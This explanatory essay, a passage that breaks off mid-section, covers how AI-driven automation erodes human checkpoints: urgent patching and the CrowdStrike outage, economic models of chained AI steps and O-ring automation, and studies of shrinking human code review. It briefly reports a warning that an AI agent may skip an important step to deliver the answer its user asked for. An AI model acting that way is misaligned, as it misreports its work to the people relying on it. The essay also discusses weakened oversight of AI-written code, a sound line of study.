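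Three days is short for a large organisation, but people can still test and approve a patch in that time. Other deadlines are longer. In November attackers were already using a flaw in Microsoft Outlook, and CISA gave agencies about 20 days, until the end of the month, to patch it (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*).

Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on a comparison like the one in DARPA's 2016 contest. To use invented figures, suppose a break-in would cost a company $2 million and a bad patch $100,000, and that one patch in 50 is bad but a week of testing would catch the bad ones. Installing at once then has an expected cost of $2,000. Waiting a week has a higher expected cost only if the chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw is above 1 in 7,000 a day. That chance may be well below this level for a flaw that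 no attacker knows about, and far above it for one that attackers are exploiting automatically. A company can therefore reasonably test one patch for a week and install another within the hour.

*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known. Patches came out on 21 October 2026, and many organisations needed to install them urgently. *EU cybersecurity team says unpatched PHP sites may need to go offline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the team advised anyone who could not patch to consider disconnecting. Dozens of sites went offline briefly while staff installed the fix. Like a trading halt, this gave people time to do the work themselves, but it stopped the service.

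### The outages of November 2026

The following month, several large computer systems failed within a week, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft's email and office services went down on 11 November. On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had a software bug on 16 November, and Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages the next day.

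The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused any of them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI agents were not involved.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, did link one of the outages to urgent patching. He told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems unable to restart, and added, "That is what has happened at the NSA today." The NSA said that an internal classified network had gone offline during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both could be true, since an agency can schedule an urgent patch as maintenance. But the evidence that AI's discoveries contributed to an outage that week is Clayton's statement about one of them. That statement is evidence of haste rather than of automated installation, because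 he did not say that a machine had installed the patches without approval.

### CrowdStrike and the automatic last step

The security company CrowdStrike had already shown how much damage automatic installation can do. Its Falcon software monitors customers' computers for attacks. CrowdStrike sent Falcon new detection instructions, often several times a day, without asking each customer to approve them, because instructions for spotting a new attack are much less useful a week later.

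At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file for its Falcon security software. The file's instructions called for 21 pieces of data, but Falcon supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, including some at airlines, banks and hospitals. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could receive the correction. Automatic installation had saved staff a little work every day, but now they had to repair a huge number of computers one at a time.

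CrowdStrike did have a program that automatically checked each file before release, but that program contained an error of its own and passed the faulty file. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon as a precaution. That setting applied only to the software, not to the detection files, so their machines crashed too.

CrowdStrike's remedy was staged rollout, which sends an update to a small group of machines first and continues only if they keep working. The company also gave customers more control over when they receive new detection files. If the faulty file had gone first to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A program can decide whether to continue, because it can easily detect that a computer has stopped responding. Staged rollout therefore restores slack without requiring a person to approve each update.

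That slack leaves most machines unprotected while the update is tested on the first group. A few hours' delay matters little if attackers need days, but an update delayed that long would have been useless against Slammer once the worm was spreading. Staged rollout also catches only faults that appear soon after installation. The defect in Microsoft's network fix stayed hidden for months, so a trial on a first group of machines would probably have missed it.

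### Should a person approve each fix?

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argues for more automation because current methods of finding and patching flaws are slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce. DARPA does not sell security products, but several others who favour speeding up this work do. Anthropic, which sells Claude Security, advises organisations to spend less time testing and installing patches. Ivanti's Goettl favours continuous patching for operating systems and browsers, which Ivanti's products help customers do. Their commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, though neither company asks customers to let machines approve everything. Anthropic still uses human reviewers for some of its own reports.

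In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026), a Vanderbilt University professor and former Pentagon official, recalls letting patches "bake in" while other organisations found the faults in them, and argues that companies can no longer wait like this. Attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days. But Goldstein also warns that an AI agent may skip an important step to deliver the answer its user asked for, and insists that a person who understands the system must approve whatever goes live.

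That caution has some support. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at creating patches as at exploiting flaws. Someone who knows a system may also notice that a patch will interfere with equipment that no automatic test covers.

The weakness of Goldstein's position is the number of fixes. A person examining each of Microsoft's 1,093 November fixes in a 40-hour week would have about two minutes for each. In practice, an administrator tries the whole update on a few machines and then approves it, which is already a small staged rollout. The administrator's approval adds something only if they know what to look for and have time to look. If approving updates has become a habit, a program that watches the test machines may do the job better.

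The case for human approval is stronger for some systems than for others. A hospital can let its office laptops update themselves overnight in stages, and still require an engineer to approve any change to the computers that monitor patients. Other protections can give the engineer time to do this. Anthropic itself recommends stricter default settings, stronger log-in checks and detailed activity records because they improve security without relying on any one patch arriving in time. Disconnecting the monitoring computers from the public internet would also help. These measures loosen the coupling between the discovery of a flaw and the need to fix it, so the computers have some protection while the engineer examines the patch.

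## Office work: why a step next to an automated one is automated too

Most office work is less urgent than stopping an attack on a computer network. An invoice can usually wait until the afternoon, and someone who falls behind can ask a colleague for help. If firms still remove people from the steps next to automated ones, they probably do it to save money. Some of the savings come from no longer paying people to check a machine's work.

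*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows when that saving is large enough for a firm to give AI a step that a person could do more cheaply.

### One check at the end of a chain

Their model treats a piece of work as a fixed sequence of steps that must all succeed. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and then check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, passing each result to the next step unchecked. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain, and a worker checks only the last step's output. In their example of a data scientist's job, the worker defines the business question and presents the findings. AI fetches the data, analyses it and drafts the report, and the worker checks only the draft.

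Suppose a worker needs t minutes to instruct the AI and check one attempt at a step, and the AI succeeds with probability q. The worker rejects each failure and asks again, which takes 1/q attempts on average, or t/q minutes. A chain succeeds only if every step in it does. If the steps fail independently, the chain's chance of success is the product of their separate chances:

expected cost of a chain = time to check the last step / (q1 × q2 × … × qn)

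Adding a step to a chain makes the chain fail more often but doesn't increase the time the worker spends on each check. Under the model's assumptions, running the AI again is free, so the worker's time is the only cost.

### Giving AI a step that is cheaper by hand

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three abstract steps. As a concrete example, suppose an analyst has to collect figures from many files, select the comparable ones, and draft a summary. If we treat the paper's numbers as minutes, the times for each step on its own are as follows.

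| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI and a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | 25 | 25 | 95% | 25/0.95 = 26.3 |
| Selecting | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 3.5/0.3 = 11.7 |
| Drafting | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4/0.9 = 4.4 |

A manager who looked at each step separately would have the analyst collect and select by hand, and use AI only for the draft. Comparing costs for the whole job would lead the manager to a different choice.

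| Arrangement | Analyst's expected time |
|---|---|
| Collect and select by hand; AI drafts, analyst checks | 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 |
| Collect by hand; AI selects and drafts, analyst checks the draft | 25 + 4/(0.3 × 0.9) = 39.8 |
| AI collects and selects, analyst checks the selection; AI drafts, analyst checks the draft | 3.5/(0.95 × 0.3) + 4/0.9 = 16.7 |
| AI does all three, analyst checks only the draft | 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 |

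Having AI do the selection step takes the least time overall, even though AI fails at it 70% of the time. The analyst could select by hand in 6 minutes, about half the time it takes to get a correct selection from the AI, but would need correct figures to select from. Somebody would have to spend 25 minutes collecting those figures, or slightly longer checking the AI's collection. When AI both collects and selects, nobody has to collect the figures or check the collection.

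This saving comes from removing 31 minutes of manual work, not from the AI's skill at selecting. The AI's mistakes at that step add almost 11 minutes to the full chain, which would take 4.7 minutes if the AI always selected correctly. By the same formulas, the analyst should go back to selecting by hand only if the AI's success rate at that step fell below about 12%. Between 12% and 22%, the arrangement that takes the least time would have the AI select and the analyst check the selection before the AI starts drafting.

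Even at the original 30%, that extra check would add only 1.1 minutes to the job. In this example, having a person check the middle step takes much less time than having a person do it by hand.

Demirer and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the effect, but they also prove more generally that some combination of neighbouring steps would make it cheapest to hand a step to AI, however large a person's advantage at that step. In their model, a step that AI has taken over never returns to a person as AI becomes more reliable at that step or its neighbours.

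The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, AI is fairly well suited to two steps and badly suited to two others. If the two kinds of step alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check, and the time falls to 24.2 minutes.

The change can also be abrupt. Demirer and colleagues consider only the selecting and drafting steps and let the AI gradually improve. For a long time the worker keeps selecting by hand. Once the AI succeeds at selecting a little over 40% of the time, chaining the two steps with AI takes less time, even though selecting alone would still take about 8 minutes with AI and 6 by hand. A person can therefore lose a step well before AI is better at it, and after a long period in which improvements in AI seemed not to affect that step.

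### If the last check misses errors

The formula assumes that the worker catches every failure. In the full chain, the analyst sees about four drafts on average and has to reject all but the last, so missing an occasional faulty draft matters more than it would if most drafts were good. If the analyst misses one faulty draft in ten, about 22% of the summaries they accept will be faulty. If the analyst does the collecting and selecting by hand, without mistakes, the figure is about 1%.

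Careless checking also makes the chain look more efficient to a manager who counts only working time, because the analyst accepts a draft sooner and the measured time falls from 15.6 minutes to 12.1. The chain stops being worthwhile only if a faulty summary does harm equivalent to more than about 109 minutes of the analyst's time, roughly three times what the job takes with the first two steps done by hand. A faulty tax return could easily do that much harm, though a faulty internal memo may not.

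A more serious problem is that the model assumes a 4-minute check of the draft reveals the same errors as a 25-minute check of the collected figures. This is plausible for computer code that either runs or crashes, but much less so for a summary, where a wrong figure can look as reasonable as a right one. If the final check caught every mistake in selecting and drafting but none in collecting, 5% of accepted summaries would be wrong. The chain would still take less work unless each error created nearly seven hours of extra work, so a firm might knowingly accept the errors.

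Demirer and colleagues allow for a final check that takes longer as the chain grows. Chaining still saves time as long as each added step lengthens the check by less than the step would take on its own. In the collecting step, a thorough check takes as long as the work, so most of the advantage would disappear. Their model does not include how well people catch errors at such a check.

### What the records of AI use show

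If firms chain steps together, the steps that AI does should be next to each other more often than they would be by chance. Demirer and colleagues tested this with two catalogues of work. O*NET, a US government database, lists roughly 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. The American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC) lists 13,482 steps in business processes such as procurement and after-sales service, in the order people perform them.

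The researchers used Anthropic's classification of millions of conversations with its Claude models to find out which O*NET tasks AI does. They counted a task as done by AI if the conversations about it could be classified, and otherwise as done by hand. O*NET doesn't list an occupation's tasks in order, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put them in the most reasonable order. They gave each APQC step the label of the most similar O*NET task. Many steps had no good match, so only 4% of APQC's steps were marked as done by AI, compared with 13% of O*NET's tasks.

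The average unbroken run of AI-done steps was 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the APQC data. Both averages were longer than those from 1,000 shuffles of the steps, so AI-done steps do cluster, but only slightly. The great majority of runs in the APQC data were a single step, which in the model a person still checks.

A more demanding test compared similar tasks in different occupations. AI was about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after. Much of that difference arose because some occupations involve more work that suits AI. After Demirer and colleagues controlled for occupation group or type of activity, a difference of 4 to 6 points remained, which is substantial when AI does only 13% of tasks overall. With these controls, whether AI did a task two places away made no clear difference.

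The finding fits the chaining model, but it could also have a simpler explanation. Somebody who has opened Claude to write a letter may use it for the next task because it is already open, and then read both results carefully. The main analysis cannot distinguish these cases because it groups tasks people do with AI together with tasks they delegate to it. When Demirer and colleagues looked only at tasks that people mostly delegated, the association with neighbouring tasks was weaker and often statistically insignificant. So there is better evidence that people use AI for adjacent steps than that they have stopped checking between them.

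The records also cover only one point in time, so they cannot show whether one step was automated before its neighbour, let alone whether one change caused the other. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations. Relying on GPT-5-mini to order the steps is another weakness, but a smaller one than it may seem, because ten differently worded prompts led to the same conclusions and the method largely recovered the correct order in processes where it was already known. The clustering in the APQC data does not depend on a language model's ordering.

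In their last test, Demirer and colleagues compared APQC processes with the same share of steps that suit AI, and found that AI did less of the work where those steps were more scattered. The O*NET data showed no clear effect. The researchers suggest that the effect is visible only where people have recorded the real order of the work. That is reasonable, but the effect may also be confined to the routine business processes that APQC covers.

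Automation could also spread between tasks that never follow one another. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models how this could happen through data. An automated task produces records that developers can use to train AI for similar tasks, which produce records of their own once automated. A customer-service system's call transcripts might help somebody automate sales calls, even if a different department handles sales. In the model, if such links eventually connect every task, automation reaches nearly all of them, though the last ones very slowly. This is so far a theoretical result about whole economies, and the model does not include checks or checkpoints.

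### What it costs to pass work on

In the three-step example, the analyst's main difficulty is the hand-off before the selection. Suppose the AI listed the source of every figure and flagged the doubtful ones, so that the analyst could check the collection in 4 minutes instead of 25. If AI then did the collecting and drafting and the analyst selected by hand, the work would take 4/0.95 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 14.7 minutes, compared with 15.6 minutes for the full chain. A firm could therefore make it worthwhile to keep a person at the middle step by making the previous step's output easier to check, even if that person worked no faster.

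Passing work between people also takes time and effort, because the person handing it over has to explain what they did and why, and the recipient has to reconstruct the context. Demirer and colleagues use this to explain why jobs combine tasks that need very different levels of skill. A university could pay someone a lower wage than a professor's to wipe the board, but the lecture would have to stop while the professor found that person and explained what to do.

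In their model a job's pay rate depends on all the skills it requires, including those the worker is not using at that moment. The cost of a job is therefore:

cost of a job = total skill × (time on its tasks + time spent handing over)

Suppose three tasks need skill levels of 3, 1 and 2, and take 1, 2 and 2 hours respectively. Handing off the work takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. With a separate worker for each task, the cost is 3 × 4 + 1 × 2.5 + 2 × 2 = 18.5. Giving the first two tasks to the same worker lowers the cost slightly, to 4 × 3.5 + 2 × 2 = 18, because it avoids the long hand-off.

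If AI does the first task and the person checking its work needs a skill level of only 1, with all times unchanged, separate workers cost 10.5 and the combined job costs 11. The hand-off takes as long as before, but a less skilled, lower-paid worker does it, so the firm splits the job. AI can also favor the combined job. If it made the first task much shorter as well, the firm would pay for less unused skill when one worker did both tasks. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether AI will generally make jobs broader or narrower.

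In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that automating a task within a job tends to split the job if the machine has a standardised interface, so that anybody can use its output, and to widen the job if whoever runs the machine needs to know the surrounding work. Managers could check which of these conditions applies. Gans also finds that AI which only helps people pick up where somebody else left off can change who does what without automating any task.

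Links between tasks can also delay automation. Mechanical telephone switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began automating its operators' work only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute much of the delay to the operators' connections with nearly every other part of the business. The same interdependence makes it attractive to automate a chain of tasks, but here AT&T had to change the neighbouring work before it could benefit.

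### Why the remaining human work can become more valuable

The chaining model leaves out that a worker who no longer does one task can spend longer on the others and do them better, which could be a reason to keep people on those tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this effect. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used the term "O-ring" in 1993 for production in which one bad part can ruin the whole product, so the qualities of the parts multiply instead of adding up.

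Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. A worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. The worker divides the time equally, so output is (ah/n)^n. If the firm automates k tasks with machines of quality θ, the worker divides the same hours among the remaining tasks, and output becomes:

θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

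Suppose a lawyer has six hours for reviewing documents, planning strategy and advising the client. Each hour spent on a task adds one unit to its quality, and output is the product of the three qualities. If the lawyer spends two hours on each task, output is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine reviews the documents with a quality of 3, the lawyer can spend three hours on each of the other tasks, and output rises to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Even a machine with a quality of 1, half the lawyer's, would raise output slightly, to 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. Gans and Goldfarb call this shift of time to the remaining tasks the focus mechanism.

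The size of the focus effect depends on how much extra time improves quality. If twice the time gives twice the quality, as assumed here, output breaks even when the machine is only 44% as good as the lawyer. If quality rises only with the square root of time, so that each extra hour helps less than the last, the machine has to be two-thirds as good. For a task where extra time makes no difference, such as signing a form, there is no focus effect.

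People also have to spend the saved time on the remaining work. In a 2023 experiment reproduced in Autor's *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let some of them use ChatGPT. Average time fell from 27 minutes to 17, and grades improved. But a third of the ChatGPT users said they submitted its first answer unedited. Those who said they edited it were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and longer editing did not lead to better grades. These were short, one-off tasks, and a lawyer who wants to keep a client may well use the time differently. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people will put every saved hour into better work.

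Longer-term evidence suggests that the effect depends on which tasks a job loses. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two jobs in which computers took over routine work in a similar way. The remaining accounting work demanded more expertise, while inventory work became easier to enter but paid less. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, Autor explains that automation can remove either the supporting tasks around a person's expertise or the expert task itself. The focus mechanism describes the accounting clerks much better than the inventory clerks.

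### Why firms may automate several tasks at once

The multiplication that makes the remaining human work valuable also makes machines more valuable to one another. If the lawyer's firm rents machines of quality 3 for two of the tasks, the lawyer spends all six hours on the third, and output rises to 3 × 3 × 6 = 54. Suppose each unit of output earns $1 and each machine costs $20. Before paying the lawyer, the firm has:

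| Tasks automated | Output | Machine costs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| One | $27 | $20 | $7 |
| Two | $54 | $40 | $14 |

Automating either task alone would lose money, but automating both is the best choice. The first machine adds $19 of output and the second adds $27, because the second multiplies work that the first has already improved. A firm like this may leave its staff's tasks alone for years and then automate two of them together. An observer might wrongly conclude that automating one had forced the firm to automate the other.

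The lawyer still has a job because automating the last task too would reduce output from $54 to $27. But this protection depends on the quality of the machines, θ. With two tasks already automated, using the lawyer instead of a third machine adds θ² × (6 − θ) dollars to output. As θ rises from 1 to 6 in steps of 1, that amount goes from $5 to $16, $27, $32, $25 and finally $0. Better machines at first make the lawyer more valuable because they improve everything else that goes into the product. Later they make the lawyer unnecessary, and the added output falls from its peak to zero in only two steps, so a rising wage is weak evidence that a job is safe.

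The number of tasks left to people also matters. Imas points out that a firm gains most from automating the last human task in a job, because only then can it stop paying for the worker. A firm has far more reason to spend $10 million on installing a system if it replaces the only task people still do than if they would still have 19 others. Imas therefore worries more about long-distance truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have many tasks and would still be needed after AI took over several of them.

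Even where people keep the most valuable task, a firm may need fewer of them. If each worker becomes ten times as productive and customers buy no more than before, the firm needs only a tenth of the staff. If lower prices or better service attract enough new customers, it may hire more people instead.

### When each force wins

The two models can give opposite advice about the same step because each leaves out the most important part of the other. In the chaining model, a step is either right or wrong, so an analyst can't improve the summary by spending longer on the selection. In the O-ring model, tasks have no order and nobody spends time on checks or hand-offs, so a firm gains nothing from removing a person just because they work between two machines.

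As a rough test, the firm should keep an analyst selecting figures by hand if their judgement, including any errors it prevents, is worth the extra 19.8 minutes this takes compared with the full chain. It probably isn't for a weekly sales summary, but it almost certainly is for evidence in a court case, where one misleading figure could lose the case. A check on the AI's selection adds only 1.1 minutes to the full chain, so it needs to prevent much less harm to be worthwhile.

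Chaining should therefore be the stronger effect where a quick check at the end catches most mistakes, trying again is easy, and extra human care in the middle steps makes no difference a customer would notice. The focus mechanism should be stronger where the quality of the result depends on human judgement that machines cannot yet match. Many jobs contain both kinds of work. The data scientist may lose the steps between the business question and the report, and use the time saved to ask a better question.

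People can easily misjudge how much human work automation will leave. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this may happen, but that there may instead be less work and fewer people doing it. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) also warns that a system's success rate on routine cases does not reveal whether the remaining cases are more expensive than average. If 90 of 100 invoices take a minute each and the other 10 take 20 minutes each, automating the 90 easy ones removes only 31% of the work. An office that cut its staff by 90% because the system handled 90% of invoices would soon have a backlog of difficult ones, which would give it a new reason to automate their approval too.

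## Code review where AI writes the code

Software companies, unlike most offices, record who checked a piece of work and how closely. Their programmers submit changes through systems that log who wrote each change, who reviewed it and what the reviewers wrote about it. These logs show what happened to human review when AI greatly increased the amount of code to review.

### What a pull request is, and what review is for

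A programmer who wants to change a product's code usually works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the shared version. One or more colleagues read the changes, comment on particular lines and may ask for corrections. The programmer revises the code until a reviewer approves or rejects it. In code review, the reviewer judges a finished piece of work, whereas an AI agent may need approval before it runs a single command.

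*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists several purposes of code review besides catching mistakes: improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the result. One developer interviewed for the paper called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", and so hesitated to let an AI agent do it alone.

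Organisations disagree about whether people must review code written by AI. The company StrongDM tells its AI agents that humans must not review code, while the volunteers behind the Debian operating system require human review of every pull request. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of the 1,000 most popular open-source projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Of these, 118 had a policy on AI, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

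### A company orders its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, and it set no budget limit on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

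The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company was labelling about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the data are not enough to determine how much of it was also due to AI.

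The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests across the company grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

The table shows how the company handled the extra work. The last two columns convert the percentages into numbers of pull requests, assuming 100 arrived in a period before the order and 310 in an equally long period at the end of the study.

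| | Share before | Share at the end | Number before | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Written comment from a person | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval from a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% | 50 | about 150 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% | 19 | 260 |

People were reviewing more pull requests than ever but a smaller share of the total, and the number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The logs cannot show whether reviewers who approved without comment had read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or had barely looked at it.

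Careful review also became slower. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from the first piece of code to the merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because the company sent fewer of them through careful review. Late in the study, the company also began letting software approve some changes. In the chaining model of office work, a firm can drop the checks between steps because a person still checks the end result, but this company weakened that final check.

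### What merge and revert rates can miss

There is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If weaker review had let through many more faulty changes, developers should have had to undo more of them, but the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature.

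Merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that quality held up. A steady merge rate could mean that the code was as good as before or that reviewers had become more lenient. Reverts reveal only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change, so they don't reveal undiscovered security flaws or code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. The share of reverts also falls whenever other pull requests grow faster. At the April 2026 level of AI use, He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times.

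Bug fixes rose 2.6 times on the same basis, faster than the total. He and his colleagues could not tell whether AI was helping the company clear a backlog of old faults or whether the extra fixes repaired new faults in AI-written code. If the faults were new, part of the increase in output was work that AI had created.

These measures don't cover the other purposes of review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of developers said that review now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. Authors also seemed to know their own changes less well. Of the respondents, 49% said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said it had become less common. Respondents were more evenly split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the code, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

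### Did the volume bring in the AI reviewers?

The company seems to have introduced AI writing and AI review as parts of one programme, rather than automating review because faster writing forced it to. AI review overtook human review within months of the June 2025 order, but output per developer did not come close to doubling until the following April. AI review also arrived for all developers at about the same time, whether or not they used AI to write their code. Reviewers' limited capacity better explains the decline in human review, which continued as the volume of code grew and the queue for careful review lengthened.

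To investigate the direction of causation, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. One interviewee had built an AI review agent after realising that "I could be spending 8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews". In the survey, people who found it difficult to keep up with reviews outnumbered those who did not by 3.4 to 1. Keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted writing began for 56% of respondents, and easier for 22%.

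Newman and colleagues found no evidence that AI review relieved this pressure. They tried four measures of how much respondents used or encountered AI review, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not (a correlation of 0.16). Together with the interviews, this suggests that people turn to AI reviewers because they have too much to review.

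The survey could not establish this alone. It took place at a single point in time, only about 9% of the people invited responded, and 82% of respondents already used AI for review, which left few others to compare them with. The interview sample is small, but it is better evidence on this question because interviewees gave their own reasons for adopting AI review.

Among respondents, 78% said AI improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it made them faster. Reviewers can still fall further behind if there is more to review. If AI cuts the time per review from 10 minutes to 7 but the number of reviews doubles from 48 to 96 a day, eight hours of work becomes more than eleven.

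In the survey, 71% of respondents also said that when reviewing they now paid more attention to larger questions, such as a change's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. Of those who described how they used AI, 79% had it help them understand a pull request, and 23% let it post comments without editing them. Reviewers had reason to be careful, because 54% of respondents said AI comments missed something important at least half the time.

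The remedy respondents most often rated among the two most helpful was requiring authors to check their own changes before asking a colleague to review them. Others had seen their teams assign more people or hours to review (31%) or block pull requests above a certain size (18%). None of these measures requires removing the reviewer.

### Review inside an AI laboratory

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports the same problem at Anthropic, where code output per engineer had tripled in a year and review had become a bottleneck. The company responded with a group of AI agents that search each pull request for faults, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. The share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. That figure appears to include comments written by AI, whereas He and colleagues found that human comments became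 rarer at the company they studied.

Anthropic sells this tool, and each review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Reviews for a developer who opens 44 pull requests a month, as at the other company, would cost roughly $660 to $1,100 a month. The tool does not approve pull requests, and Anthropic described approval as "still a human call".

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March 2026 survey, its research staff estimated their own gain at about four times, and Anthropic thought even that was somewhat high.

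An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic before anyone can merge it. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website, which engineers had missed. This is a strong argument for adding an AI reviewer but not for relying on one alone, since about two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through. AI review also did not remove the human review bottleneck, which Anthropic was still reporting in June.

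### Amdahl's law

Anthropic explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing named after the engineer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a piece of software takes 80 hours to write and 20 to review. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 30, so the whole job is done about 3.3 times faster. Review still takes 20 hours, but its share of the total rises from 20% to 67%.

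| | Writing | Review | Total | Overall speed-up | Review's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 hours | 20 hours | 100 hours | 1 | 20% |
| Writing eight times faster | 10 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours | 3.3 | 67% |
| Writing takes no time | 0 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | 5 | 100% |
| Writing eight times faster, review twice as fast | 10 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours | 5 | 50% |

Once AI makes writing code eight times faster, doubling the speed of review saves as much time as making writing instantaneous. Before AI, doubling review speed would have cut the total from 100 hours to 90, letting a team finish 11% more work in the same time. Afterwards, it cuts the total from 30 hours to 20, letting the team finish 50% more. Both changes save ten hours, but the manager has a much stronger reason to want the second. Pressure to speed up human review can therefore grow even if reviewers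 are as good and as fast as before.

The calculation assumes that AI-written code takes no longer to review. In the study by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, though some of that time was spent waiting. The calculation also assumes that writing and review happen one after the other, but a reviewer can read one change while the author writes the next. A company's output then depends on how many reviewers it has, and it can hire more. A company can use Amdahl's law to calculate how much it would gain by speeding up review, but not to choose between machines, extra staff, and smaller and clearer changes.

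### Human review in open-source AI projects

AI laboratories publish little about how closely their staff read AI-written code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also measured human review in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first three months of 2024, before AI coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

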